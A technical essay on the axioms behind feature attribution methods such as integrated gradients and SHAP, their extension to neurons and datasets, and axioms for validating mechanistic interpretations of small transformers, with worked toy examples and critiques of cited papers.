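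The paper is a preprint by independent researchers, dated May 2026, with no indication of peer review. AI agents wrote most of the Lean proofs in a single session. Lean rejects invalid proofs whoever writes them, and the formalisation exposed two contradictions in the original assumptions, which makes the AI authorship less worrying. But Lean does not check the surrounding text, which contains errors. One is the claim that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although integrated gradients satisfy both.

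As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues average the importance scores of independently trained models and accept ties between features that the data can't separate. They report that averaging 25 models brings the rate of reversals below 1%. The resulting ranking describes what the training procedure tends to produce, so a bank that has to explain the one model it uses still needs that model's own scores, which don't change until the bank retrains it.

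### Axioms that conflict

The standard axioms can't contradict one another, because several methods satisfy all of them. Contradictions appear when researchers modify the axioms to make them more informative about the model, and Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove three such cases.

One modified version of completeness drops the baseline and requires the scores to add up to F(x). For a model with a constant output of 5, the scores must then add up to 5, but the dummy axiom requires every score to be zero.

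Another proposal is a local version of the dummy axiom, which requires a feature to score zero wherever the model ignores it near the input. This would give an auditor checking for spurious features the guarantee that the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues rules out. However, the local axiom conflicts with completeness. For example, if a model outputs 0 for negative x and 1 otherwise, small changes in x don't affect the output at an input far above zero, so the local axiom requires x to score 0. But with a negative baseline, completeness requires x to score 1, because the output is 1 higher than at the baseline.

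A stronger form of symmetry requires equal scores whenever the model treats two features alike, even if their values differ. The model x₁ + x₂ treats its two features alike, but at the input (3, 1) with a baseline of zero, completeness, dummy and linearity together force scores of 3 and 1, which violates this requirement.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that the usual axioms are too restrictive, and of these they keep only linearity. They start with the simplest models, indicator functions, which output 1 inside a box of inputs and 0 outside. The user chooses each feature's score for each box. Sums of indicator functions can approximate any continuous model as closely as desired, so linearity and a continuity condition determine the scores for all other models.

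With two features between 0 and 1, one natural choice gives feature 1 a score of zero if x₁ lies outside the box's range for that feature, and otherwise the width of the box in the other direction. For a general model, feature 1 then receives ∫₀¹ F(x₁, y) dy, the average output over the other feature with x₁ fixed. For the AND network ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (0, 1), the scores are 0 and ½. They are not complete, because they sum to ½ while the output is 0 both at this input and at the baseline (0, 0). But they show that the second feature can matter, which can't be seen from complete methods such as integrated gradients and the Shapley value, since these score both features zero at this input.

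Giving up completeness doesn't by itself solve the original problem. With a single feature, the same choice reduces to F(x), so f and g both score 1 again. But the framework also allows a score of F(1) − F(0.9), which is 0.1 for f and −0.2 for g. In general, each score is a weighted sum or integral of the model's outputs, and the weights determine what the score measures. Taimeskhanov and Garreau also look for the weights that work best by a stated criterion, such as finding all the features with large coefficients in a linear model, but to do this they need to know the right answers in advance.

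### What the scores do establish

Defenders of the axioms can reply that the scores were never meant to predict the effect of further changes. A score of 1 for both f and g correctly measures how much the feature contributed to the change from the baseline. Taimeskhanov and Garreau's own results support this reading. They prove that if a model depends on only one feature, completeness and dummy force that feature's score to equal the change in output and all other scores to be zero. Caraker and colleagues likewise say their result is not a criticism of SHAP, which correctly computes the Shapley values of each model.

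The axioms also exclude bad methods. A rule that divides the change in output equally among all features is complete and linear, but it violates the dummy axiom because it credits features that the model never uses. Without the axioms, it would be hard to fault such a rule except by saying that its results look odd.

This defence is sound, but the scores are harder to interpret when features interact. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), integrated gradients and the Shapley value both satisfy the standard axioms, yet they divide the same change in output differently between the two features. A user who wants to know each feature's contribution must first choose a definition of contribution.

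The argument against guessing also applies to explanations of whole networks. If two networks differ in some behaviour but receive the same explanation, no one can reliably tell from the explanation which behaviour a network has. A global guarantee modelled on the attribution axioms should therefore specify the question it answers, the inputs it covers and how often the answer may be wrong.

A bound on an explanation's error can be enough to answer some questions about a network but not others. Suppose a simple model T stays within 0.01 of a network's output for every x between 0 and 1. If T rises by 0.1 between x = 0.9 and x = 1, the network's output must rise by at least 0.08. But the bound doesn't determine the network's slope at x = 1, because the output could stay within 0.01 of T and still be falling at that point.

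## Extending the axioms to inner neurons and whole datasets

The most direct way to extend explanations from one output to a whole network is to keep the attribution axioms and score more than the features of a single input. Some researchers also score the neurons inside the network. Others combine scores from many inputs into one score per feature for a whole dataset.

### Scores for inner neurons

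Integrated gradients accumulate the derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ along the straight line from baseline to input. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, divided this derivative among the neurons of a hidden layer. If the layer's activations are y₁ to yₘ, the chain rule gives ∂F/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ ∂F/∂yⱼ · ∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ, and each term is the part of feature i's effect that passes through neuron j. Integrating the terms separately gives

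Cᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂yⱼ · ∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ dt

These numbers form a table with a row for each feature and a column for each neuron. Each row adds up to the feature's integrated gradient, and each column adds up to what Dhamdhere and colleagues call the neuron's conductance. As long as no connection bypasses the layer, the whole table adds up to F(x) − F(x′), so the layer's conductances are complete.

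In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) showed that a column's total simplifies to ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂yⱼ · (dyⱼ/dt) dt. This is a path method with neurons in place of features, and the path is the one their activations follow as the input moves. The simpler formula also takes much less computation, and *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) applies it to models that rank search results.

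In the network f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) at (3, 1), each hidden activation equals its input along the line. The conductance is therefore 1.5 for the neuron ReLU(x₁) and −0.5 for ReLU(x₂), the same as the integrated gradients of x₁ and x₂.

Conductance is also linear, and a neuron scores zero if the output ignores it or if the inputs never change its activation. Dhamdhere and colleagues do not claim that it is the only measure with these properties. The known characterisation theorem for path methods doesn't show that it is, because the theorem covers only monotone paths and, as Lundstrom and colleagues point out, activations can rise and then fall. For example, suppose the output is y₁y₂. As the input moves, y₁ rises from 0 to 1 while y₂ is 0, then y₂ rises to 1, and finally y₁ falls to 0.5. The conductance of y₁ is −0.5, even though y₁ ends above its baseline and raising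 it never lowers the output.

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They scored its filters, which are groups of neurons that apply the same weights at different positions. On 100 images, they switched off the highest-scoring filters until the predicted label changed, which took 3.7 of the 5,484 filters on average. In another test, they picked the filters with the highest average scores for a class and trained a linear classifier on those alone. With five filters, it reached 69% accuracy, compared with 57% when they picked filters by gradient times activation.

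Completeness does not guarantee results like these. It requires the scores to sum to the effect of resetting the entire layer to its baseline activations, but it does not require each score to match the effect of resetting that neuron alone. In f, resetting ReLU(x₂) raises the output from 1 to 2, while its score of −0.5 corresponds to a rise of only 0.5. Shrikumar and colleagues measured this error on a classifier of handwritten digits by resetting a tenth of a layer's neurons and comparing the change in output with the sum of their scores. In the second layer, the mean error was 256 for conductance and only 146 for DeepLIFT, even though DeepLIFT lacks implementation invariance.

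Lundstrom and colleagues extended conductance to parts of an image by adding up only the rows of the table that belong to a chosen patch of pixels. This shows which neurons are responsible for the attributions in that patch. They tested it on ResNet-152, a large image classifier, with a photograph of two traffic lights. When they switched off the 1% of neurons in one layer with the highest scores for the right-hand light, the attributions moved to the left-hand light and the network's confidence rose from 0.981 to 0.996. Switching off the top 1% by ordinary conductance scattered the attributions and lowered confidence to 0.939. The test is partly circular, because integrated gradients produced both the ranking and the attribution map used to judge it.

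Their pruning experiments measured accuracy instead, so they are more independent evidence. In a convolutional layer, removing neurons in order from highest to lowest average conductance quickly destroyed the network's accuracy, while the reverse order preserved it better than random removal. In a layer near the output, the order made little difference.

### Splitting a neuron

Shrikumar and colleagues state that conductance inherits implementation invariance from integrated gradients. This is true only for networks that have the same activations in the scored layer and compute the same output from them. To see why, replace the neuron ReLU(x₁) in f with two identical copies, each with half the original outgoing weight:

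ReLU(½ReLU(x₁) + ½ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

The function and the integrated gradients of its inputs are unchanged. But at (3, 1), two neurons now have scores of 0.75 each, instead of one with 1.5. With four copies, each scores 0.375, and ReLU(x₂) becomes the neuron with the largest score in absolute value.

Any two outgoing weights that add up to 1, equal or not, leave the function unchanged. For example, weights of 2 and −1 give the copies scores of 3 and −1.5. The copies have the same activation on every input, yet one appears to raise the output and the other to lower it.

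Exact copies may be rare in trained networks, but Dhamdhere and colleagues found that a review-sentiment network spread its predictions over many filters, and described its behaviour as redundant. In such a network, a filter may score low only because other filters serve the same function.

Full implementation invariance is an unreasonable requirement for neuron scores, because two networks that compute the same function may have different numbers of neurons. In this example, the copies' scores sum to 1.5 however their weights are divided, so a score for the group is more stable than a score for each neuron. But someone has to decide which neurons to group, and the attribution axioms include no rule for that.

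### Averages over a dataset

Conductance still explains only one output at a time. The simplest way to cover a dataset is to average each feature's scores over all inputs. These averages add up to the average change in output, and averaging also preserves linearity, dummy and implementation invariance.

Even so, every feature can have an average score of zero in a network that uses all of them. Let F(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, where each feature is independently −1 or 1 with equal probability and the baseline is (0, 0). At the point (tx₁, tx₂) on the line from the baseline to the input, the derivative with respect to x₁ is tx₂, so the score of x₁ is x₁x₂ ∫₀¹ t dt = x₁x₂/2. The score of x₂ is the same. Both scores are ½ on two of the four possible inputs and −½ on the other two, so both averages are 0. But flipping the sign of either feature always flips the sign of the output. An average of zero therefore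 doesn't show that a feature is unused, even though the dummy axiom guarantees that every unused feature averages zero.

Averaging absolute values, as many people do with SHAP, gives each feature a score of ½ here. This violates linearity, and it violates completeness because the scores add up to 1 while the average change in output is 0. A score of zero still doesn't guarantee that the function ignores the feature. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows this by constructing functions that depend on a feature whose SHAP score is zero at every point in the data.

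In a simple example, the data consists of four equally likely points, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the function is F = x₁(1 − 4x₂²). The output equals x₁ at all four points. The usual form of SHAP replaces a missing feature with a value drawn at random from the data, regardless of the features that are present. At (1, 0), adding x₁ before x₂ changes the expected output from 0 to −1, because half of the random values of x₂ are 1 or −1 and give an output of −3. Adding x₁ after x₂ changes it from 0 to 1. The average of the two changes is 0, and x₁ also gets a score of 0 at the other three points. SHAP therefore attributes the entire output to x₂. This happens because SHAP uses F's values at points like (1, 1), which never occur in the data.

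Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data table independently, then averaging the SHAP scores over the shuffled table. In the example, the shuffled table includes points like (1, 1), and the average absolute score of x₁ becomes ½. They prove that if a feature scores zero at every combination of values that shuffling can produce, the function does not depend on that feature at any of those combinations. A SHAP score is a weighted average of expected outputs with the feature present, minus another with it absent. The second average can't depend on the feature, so if the score is always zero, the first can't either. The first average is an invertible transformation of F that takes functions that ignore the feature to functions that ignore it, so F must ignore the feature as well.

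A second theorem covers small scores. Suppose F has d features and outputs between 0 and 1, and a feature's average absolute score on the shuffled distribution is at most ε. Then some function that ignores the feature has a mean squared difference from F of less than d²ε. A similar bound, with an extra error term, holds for KernelSHAP, the most popular algorithm for approximating SHAP scores.

These theorems turn attribution scores into a limited guarantee about a whole model. The constant function ½ has a squared error of at most ¼, so the bound is informative only if d²ε is below ¼. With 100 features, ε must be below 0.000025. The error is also an average over shuffled data, so it could be larger on real inputs that are rare in the shuffled table.

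Lelièvre and Chen (2024), in *Integrated Gradient Correlation*, avoid the cancellation differently. Before averaging, they multiply each score Aⱼ by the difference between the true answer y and its mean μ:

IGCⱼ = E[Aⱼ · (y − μ)] / (σ_F σ_y)

Here σ_F and σ_y are the standard deviations of the predictions and the true answers. By completeness, each prediction is the sum of its scores plus a constant, and the constant drops out because y − μ averages to zero. The dataset scores therefore add up to the correlation between predictions and true answers. If the model computes x₁x₂ and the true answer is also x₁x₂, each feature scores ½.

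Lelièvre and Chen applied the method to a network that predicted the contrast of an image from scans of the viewer's visual cortex, with a correlation of 0.56. V1, an early visual area, had strongly positive scores, while the next areas had negative ones. Lelièvre and Chen interpret the negative scores as corrections to V1's overestimates. The method suits brain scans because each input always stands for the same place in the brain, but it would not suit photographs of cats, since a cat can appear anywhere in the picture.

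Using the true answers creates a different blind spot. Suppose the model is x₁ + x₂ and the true answer is x₁, where each input is independently −1 or 1. The model relies equally on both features, but x₂ scores 0 because it is unrelated to the true answer, while x₁ gets the full correlation of 0.71. An auditor looking for features that the model should ignore would miss x₂.

### Clustering the scores

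One set of scores for a whole dataset can also hide differences in how the network treats groups of inputs. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues, 2019) introduced global attribution mapping, which clusters inputs by their attributions. It takes the absolute values of each input's scores, scales them to add up to 1, and compares inputs by how differently they rank the features, giving more weight to high-scoring features. Each cluster's explanation consists of its most central member's scores and the cluster's size.

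In a test with 2,000 synthetic examples, only feature A predicted the class in one half and only feature B in the other. Using LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs around each input, the method found clusters of 953 and 1,047 examples. One cluster's explanation gave 93% of the weight to A, and the other's gave 95% to B. With integrated gradients, the clusters contained 610 and 1,390 examples, and their sizes varied greatly with the baseline. In a separate study of a credit model, 55 online workers used the resulting charts to identify three features of pure noise and were right in 94% of cases.

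For x₁x₂, the method gives a single cluster with scores of ½ and ½, so neither feature disappears. The absolute values, not the clustering, produce this result, but they also remove the direction of the effect. The functions −x₁x₂ and x₁ + x₂ receive the same explanation.

Clustering the original signed scores would preserve more. In any grouping of inputs, even a random one, the average scores add up to the group's average change in output. A tight cluster gives a stronger result, because if each input's scores differ from the cluster centre's by at most r in total, completeness guarantees that the input's change in output is within r of the sum of the centre's scores. For x₁x₂ there are two clusters with r = 0, one for equal inputs and one for unequal inputs. Together they describe the function perfectly, but only because a simple rule determines which cluster each input belongs to. Without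 such a rule, placing a new input means computing its attribution, which requires running the network.

All of these dataset scores keep implementation invariance if the underlying attribution method has it. They differ in the other properties:

| Dataset score | Scores add up to | Linear in the model? | Unused feature scores zero? | Does zero prove a feature unused? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average integrated gradients | Average change in output | Yes | Yes | No |
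| Average absolute SHAP | No fixed total | No | Yes | Only on shuffled data |
| Integrated gradient correlation | Correlation with true answers | No | Yes | No |
| Global attribution mapping | 1 | No | If the local method ensures it | No |

### Local explanations on unseen inputs

Some local explanations are simple functions that approximate the model in a neighbourhood, so they can make predictions for new inputs. In *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020) ask how well such explanations work beyond the m data points used to fit them. To measure the error, they draw a real input x and a nearby point x′, and take the squared difference at x between the model's output and the prediction of the explanation made for x′.

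Nagarajan and Li (2021), in *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability*, prove that, with high probability, the average error on unseen inputs is at most the average error on the fitted data plus a term proportional to ρ · R · ln m. R measures the complexity of the simple functions and typically shrinks like 1/√m. The factor ρ measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap. It is 1 if they all coincide and √m if they are completely separate, in which case more data no longer improves the bound. Wider neighbourhoods lower ρ, but a simple function usually fits them less well.

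On several small tabular datasets, Li and colleagues found neighbourhood widths at which ρ grew only about as fast as m^0.2 without a sharp rise in error. The extra term then shrinks roughly as m^−0.3, so halving it takes about ten times as much data. For images, practical neighbourhoods hardly overlap, and the bound becomes trivial. The bound also limits only the average error.

Where the bound is useful, it holds over the whole data distribution, unlike the bounds on a single explanation. But the explanation it concerns is a large collection of simple functions, one for each input. For x₁x₂ on inputs between −1 and 1, the slope in x₁ near any point equals that point's x₂, so the linear approximation changes with the input. A reader would have to compare many of these approximations to work out that the network multiplies its inputs.

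## Axioms for an explanation of the whole network

Mechanistic interpretability tries to describe the steps by which a network computes its output, which scores for neurons or datasets don't do. But researchers have not agreed on what makes such a description correct. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes five principles for inferring mechanisms from observations.

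*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest counterpart to the attribution axioms. Its axioms apply to one explanation of one network rather than to a method. They define a mechanistic interpretation just as the group axioms in algebra define a group, so a program counts as a mechanistic interpretation of the network if and only if it satisfies them.

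### Translating between activations and symbols

Palumbo and colleagues use an idea from abstract interpretation, a technique for analysing software through a simplified version of what it computes, to connect a network's lists of real numbers to the symbols in a readable program, such as "true" or "the first clause". They cut the network into a chain of components, usually layers or blocks, and write the program, which serves as the interpretation, as a chain with the same number of steps. An abstraction map αᵢ turns the activations after component i into the symbols used at that point in the interpretation. A concretization map γᵢ turns symbols back into activations, which the rest of the network can then process. The analyst must supply the program and both maps.

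For example, the AND network ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) first computes the sum s = x₁ + x₂ − 1 and then applies ReLU. On binary inputs, a two-step interpretation is "count the ones" followed by "output 1 if the count is 2, otherwise 0". Here α₁ adds 1 to s to get the count, and γ₁ subtracts 1 from the count to get s.

For an input x, let cᵢ be the network's activations after component i, and let aᵢ be the interpretation's symbols after i steps. Let hᵢ be the i-th step itself. Each axiom requires an equation to hold at every i with probability at least 1 − ε, when x comes from a chosen distribution D:

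| Axiom | What must be equal |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | αᵢ(cᵢ) and aᵢ |
| Component equivalence | αᵢ(cᵢ) and hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(cᵢ₋₁)) |
| Prefix replaceability | The network's normal output and its output when it continues from γᵢ(aᵢ) |
| Component replaceability | The network's normal output and its output when it continues from γᵢ(hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(cᵢ₋₁))) |

Under the prefix axioms, the interpretation runs from the beginning, so early mistakes carry over into later steps. Under the component axioms, each step starts from the network's own state, so it is tested alone. In the AND network at (1, 0), the sum s is 0, and α₁ turns it into a count of 1, matching the first step of the interpretation. γ₁ turns that count back into 0, and ReLU then outputs 0, as it does when the network runs normally. All four axioms hold with ε = 0 on the four binary inputs.

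At the last step, prefix equivalence bounds how often the program and the network give different outputs. This is a bound on behavioural faithfulness, like the 5% bound for the bank's decision tree. The equivalence axioms also test explanatory faithfulness when applied to earlier steps. These axioms require exact equality, so the symbols and the final output must be discrete.

An appendix adds two informal axioms about compiling the program back into a network. Strong mechanistic derivability requires the compiled network to have the same structure and weights as the original. Weak mechanistic derivability requires only the same architecture and number of parameters. Palumbo and colleagues did not check either axiom and consider both hard to establish. The weak version would reveal little about the trained weights, since it shows only that a network of that architecture and size could run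 the program.

### A transformer that solves logic problems

Palumbo and colleagues tested the four axioms on a small two-block transformer that they trained to solve 2-SAT, the task of deciding whether a formula such as "(x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂)" can be true. Each bracket is a clause, and setting x₀ to true and the other two variables to false satisfies both. The training and test data consisted of two million formulas, half of them satisfiable, each with ten clauses and up to five variables. The model reached 99.76% accuracy on the test data.

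They started with attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between positions in its input. In the first block, the second variable of each clause drew mostly on itself and the variable before it. The second block drew mainly on the positions of these second variables. They concluded that the first block parses the formula, storing each clause at the position of its second variable.

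In the second block, only 34 of 512 hidden neurons had a noticeable effect on the answer, and all 34 pushed it towards "satisfiable". Five variables allow 32 assignments of true and false, and each neuron's activity depended on which assignments made the formula true. The recovered algorithm parses the clauses, tries out assignments by brute force, and answers "satisfiable" if any neuron fires.

Palumbo and colleagues described the neurons in two ways. The more detailed description uses small decision trees, which allow exceptions. For example, neuron 36 fires if the formula is true when only x₀ and x₁ are true, unless it is also true when only x₁ and x₃ are. The simpler description lists assignments for each neuron, and the neuron fires if any assignment on its list makes the formula true. With decision trees, the measured values of ε were:

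| Axiom | Parse the clauses | Try the assignments | Combine the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Component equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 0.4% |
| Prefix replaceability | 4.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Component replaceability | 4.2% | 1.3% | 0.4% |

The definition uses one ε for all axioms and steps, so the whole interpretation has an ε of 18.2%. This is high partly because one wrong value among the 34 neurons counts as a failure. With the simpler lists, ε rises to 30.9%, but disagreement about the final answer falls from 1.3% to 0.3%. Anyone who tested only the outputs would choose the description that is worse at predicting what happens inside the network.

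The values also depend on the analyst's choices. Palumbo and colleagues treated "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or x₀" as the same clause. If they are counted as different, the parsing error rises from 0.004% to 84.9%. Ignoring the order is reasonable, since the order makes no logical difference and hardly affects the second block.

The choice of activation value in γ₂ is harder to defend. The map α₂ counts a neuron as firing if its activation is above 0.5, but γ₂ assigns an activation of 2 to every firing neuron. Without this amplification, replacing the first two components changes the answer on 24.9% of formulas instead of 1.3%. The network's final step is therefore not quite the logical OR that the interpretation describes. The network may need the combined activation of several moderately active neurons to answer "satisfiable".

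### A transformer that adds on a clock face

For their second case study, Palumbo and colleagues used a one-block transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues had interpreted in 2023. It receives two numbers a and b from 0 to 112 and outputs the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. In that interpretation, the network first represents a and b by sines and cosines at five frequencies, w = 2πk/113 for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It then uses trigonometric identities to compute the sine and cosine of w(a + b) for each frequency. For every candidate answer c, it adds up cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies, and it picks the c with the largest sum. When c is correct, a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so all five cosines are 1.

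Nanda and colleagues had given evidence similar to what the two component axioms require, but none for the prefix axioms. Palumbo and colleagues report that the interpretation satisfies all four axioms, with an ε of 0.03% and no failures in the test data. Sines and cosines are continuous, so the equivalence axioms need a rule for when two values count as equal. For the first step, Palumbo and colleagues rounded to three decimal places. For the second, they treated two states as equal if both led to the same final answers in the network and in the interpretation.

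The rule for the second step largely turns a test of the internal state into another test of the output. When Palumbo and colleagues instead rounded the second step's values to one decimal place, ε was 100%. They acknowledge that their rule limits how well the axioms can validate internal behaviour. The result supports the algorithm as an account of how the network reaches its answers, but not as a precise account of its activations.

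### What a measured ε establishes

All these values are upper limits on the failure rate, calculated with the Clopper-Pearson method. Given k failures among n independent test inputs, the method finds the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of 5%. With no failures, this is the same as the earlier calculation for 59 error-free tests, so 1,000 tests give an ε of about 0.3%. The parser's 0.004% comes from 80,000 formulas without a failure.

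Such a check takes little compute and needs no labelled data, but it covers only the distribution that the test inputs came from. The parser's description could still be wrong on every formula of a certain kind if that kind makes up less than 0.004% of the distribution. The addition network, however, has only 113² = 12,769 possible inputs, so testing all of them would replace the statistical bound with an exact count.

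One part of the 2-SAT analysis does cover every possible formula. In the first block, the attention scores split into separate contributions from the words and their positions. Palumbo and colleagues could therefore calculate the least attention a clause could receive by assuming the least favourable word at each position. They found that, in every clause except the first, the second variable always gives most of its attention to its own clause. In the first clause, the remaining attention goes only to an opening bracket, which contains no useful information. This worst-case result supports the parsing hypothesis but does not bound the error of the whole interpretation.

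### When every step is nearly right

Even if each step of an interpretation rarely fails when checked separately, the complete interpretation may fail often. If every step matches the network on some input, the complete interpretation does too, so it can fail only on inputs where at least one step fails. By the union bound, its failure rate is at most the sum of the steps' failure rates. For 20 steps that each fail on 5% of inputs, the sum is 100%, so the complete interpretation could fail on every input without violating the bound.

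An interpretation can be right about each component on most inputs and still be wrong about the network's output on every input. Suppose the inputs fall into 20 equally common groups, and a network passes one bit through 20 components, each of which flips the bit only for inputs in its own group. An interpretation in which every component leaves the bit unchanged is right about each component on 95% of inputs. But exactly one component flips the bit for any given input, so the interpretation always gets the final bit wrong.

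If the failures were independent, all 20 steps would match on 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of inputs, which is still low given that each component matches on 95%. For replaceability, Palumbo and colleagues could derive a comparable bound only by assuming that every network component is invertible and each γᵢ exactly reverses αᵢ. Ordinary networks don't meet this condition, because ReLU turns all negative numbers into zero.

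An error in one component can also have no effect on the final output. In the 2-SAT model, the component equivalence errors add up to 18.6%, but the complete interpretation disagrees with the network's answer on at most 1.3% of formulas. A wrong value for one neuron often makes no difference once the last step has combined all 34 neurons. Adding up worst-case errors therefore overestimates the total error, a problem that also affects proofs of a network's accuracy.

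To see how errors spread, Palumbo and colleagues replaced each clause in the interpretation's parser output with a random clause 1% of the time. With ten clauses, this affects almost 10% of formulas. The values for the component axioms got worse at the first step but did not change at later steps. For prefix equivalence, ε at the final answer rose from 1.3% to 3.2%. The prefix axioms therefore have to be measured separately, whether errors grow or shrink as they spread.

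### Causal abstraction and causal scrubbing

Two earlier frameworks test interpretations by intervening on the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats both the network and the readable algorithm as causal models, meaning sets of variables with a rule for computing each one. An alignment assigns each variable in the algorithm its own group of neurons and a map from their activations to the variable's value. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing the network and translating the outcome always gives the same result as translating the change and making it in the algorithm.

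Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task about two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm computes Y₁ (whether the first pair matches) and Y₂ (whether the second pair matches), then checks whether Y₁ and Y₂ are equal. If the first pair is two triangles and the second is a triangle and a square, Y₁ is true and Y₂ is false, so the answer is "false".

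To test whether certain neurons represent Y₁, researchers use a form of patching called an interchange intervention, which replaces those neurons' activations with the ones from another input whose first pair doesn't match. Making Y₁ false in the algorithm changes its answer to "true", and the network's answer should change too if the neurons represent Y₁. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. Like ε, it is an average over a chosen distribution. Some researchers instead use the largest discrepancy over all interventions, which would give a worst-case guarantee.

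*Causal Scrubbing*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, starts from the idea that an interpretation implies which activations can change without affecting the network's behaviour. The test replaces activations with ones from other inputs that the interpretation treats as equivalent, then checks whether the behaviour stays the same. Redwood Research used it to study a bracket-matching model and how a small language model continues patterns that appeared earlier in a text, which is called induction.

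Palumbo and colleagues object that causal abstraction has no concretization map and causal scrubbing has no abstraction map. In practice, both methods compare outputs and don't directly check whether the intermediate steps match. Scheurer and colleagues showed in 2023 how a false interpretation can pass such a test. Suppose an inner node computes 1/x for a positive number x, but we interpret it as holding x itself. Scrubbing replaces the node's value with its value on another input that has the same x, which is also 1/x. The output doesn't change, so the false interpretation gets a perfect score. Interchange intervention accuracy doesn't detect the mistake either.

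The objection applies more to the usual way of measuring causal abstraction than to its definition, which compares the values of all variables, including the intermediate ones. Palumbo and colleagues take their maps from abstract interpretation, which Geiger and colleagues also regard as a special case of their own theory, with the inverse of the abstraction map serving as the concretization map. Palumbo and colleagues reply that using the inverse is often impractical. If many activation patterns correspond to one symbol, the inverse contains all of them, and the network would have to process them all. A defender of causal scrubbing could add that the method is meant to test an interpretation's predictions, not to choose between interpretations that predict equally well.

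The four axioms don't fully solve the problem either. They detect the mistake about 1/x only if the maps are restricted, for instance to linear ones, since no straight line passes through more than two points of the curve 1/x. If any map is allowed, the analyst can put the missing computation into α. Suppose the analyst explains the AND network as multiplying its inputs in the first step and copying the result in the second. If α₁ maps s = 1 to 1 and every other value to 0, and γ₁ leaves the symbol unchanged, all four axioms hold with ε = 0, although the network never multiplies its inputs. A linear α₁ could not do this, because it would have to map −1, 0 and 1 to 0, 0 and 1.

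All of these tests also require someone to propose an interpretation first. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls this a clear limitation of causal abstraction, because testing the wrong alignments can miss real structure. Similarly, a high ε may result from a badly chosen α and not from the program.

A low ε doesn't show that the program is readable, since every circuit is a perfect interpretation of itself, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out. Palumbo and colleagues leave readability to the analyst's judgement because it is subjective and depends on the domain. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) discusses three measures of simplicity: the number of entities in an explanation, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These can rank the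 same explanations differently, so anyone writing an axiom of simplicity would first have to choose between them.

### Counterparts of the attribution axioms

Completeness has the clearest counterpart, which is prefix equivalence at the last step. Completeness requires attribution scores to add up to the full change in output. Prefix equivalence at the last step requires the program to reproduce the network's output on all but a share ε of inputs. The program is more informative than the scores because it also predicts outputs for new inputs. Unlike completeness, prefix equivalence has to be tested separately for each network and each program.

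Sensitivity (a) requires a nonzero score for a feature that changed the output by itself. The corresponding requirement for a whole network is that an explanation include every component that matters, and replaceability comes close to this. In the 2-SAT model, γ₁ writes average activations wherever the interpretation assigns no role. This changes 4.2% of answers, which is a rough measure of how much the interpretation leaves out.

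Redundancy can hide such omissions when a network has parallel branches. If two components do the same job and the interpretation is wrong about both, replacing one at a time may change nothing because the other still works. Palumbo and colleagues drafted an axiom that replaces any set of components at once, but it isn't efficient to check. They also couldn't fully evaluate a well-known GPT-2 circuit that identifies the indirect object of a sentence, because its published description doesn't specify how the model combines information from components with the same function.

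The dummy axiom, which gives unused features a score of zero, has no counterpart among the four axioms. An interpretation of the AND network could also record whether the count of ones is odd. Since α₁ can compute this from s, and the last step does not use it, every axiom still holds with ε = 0. The interpretation would then attribute to the network a fact that it never uses. An additional axiom could exclude this by requiring that changing any symbol in the program changes the output.

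Linearity carries over only to networks built by combining other networks. Suppose a bank averages two credit models with discrete outputs, and each has an interpretation that fails on at most a share ε of applicants. Running both interpretations and averaging their results gives an interpretation of the combined model that fails on at most 2ε of applicants. But a third network that learned the same average from scratch need not contain the two models as parts, so their interpretations may not describe it. The proof that integrated gradients is unique needs linearity because it connects the scores of different functions. Without a similar axiom, the four axioms can't single out one interpretation in the same way.

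Symmetry requires equal scores for features that play identical roles. Its nearest counterpart here is that the order of neurons in a layer does not matter. Reordering the neurons together with their weights leaves the network's function unchanged, and making the same change to α and γ leaves every ε unchanged. However, the axioms do not require identical neurons to be treated equally. If two neurons are exact copies, the interpretation can still pass even if α reads only one of them.

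An explanation of how a network works can't satisfy implementation invariance. The networks f and g from the discussion of the attribution axioms compute the same function, but the first hidden neuron is ReLU(x₁) in f and ReLU(x₁ − 1) in g. An explanation that gives the value of that neuron can't be right for both networks, and one that leaves out every such difference describes only the function they share. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted attributions to ignore differences that arise by accident in training, but a mechanistic interpretation has to describe the mechanism that training happened to produce.

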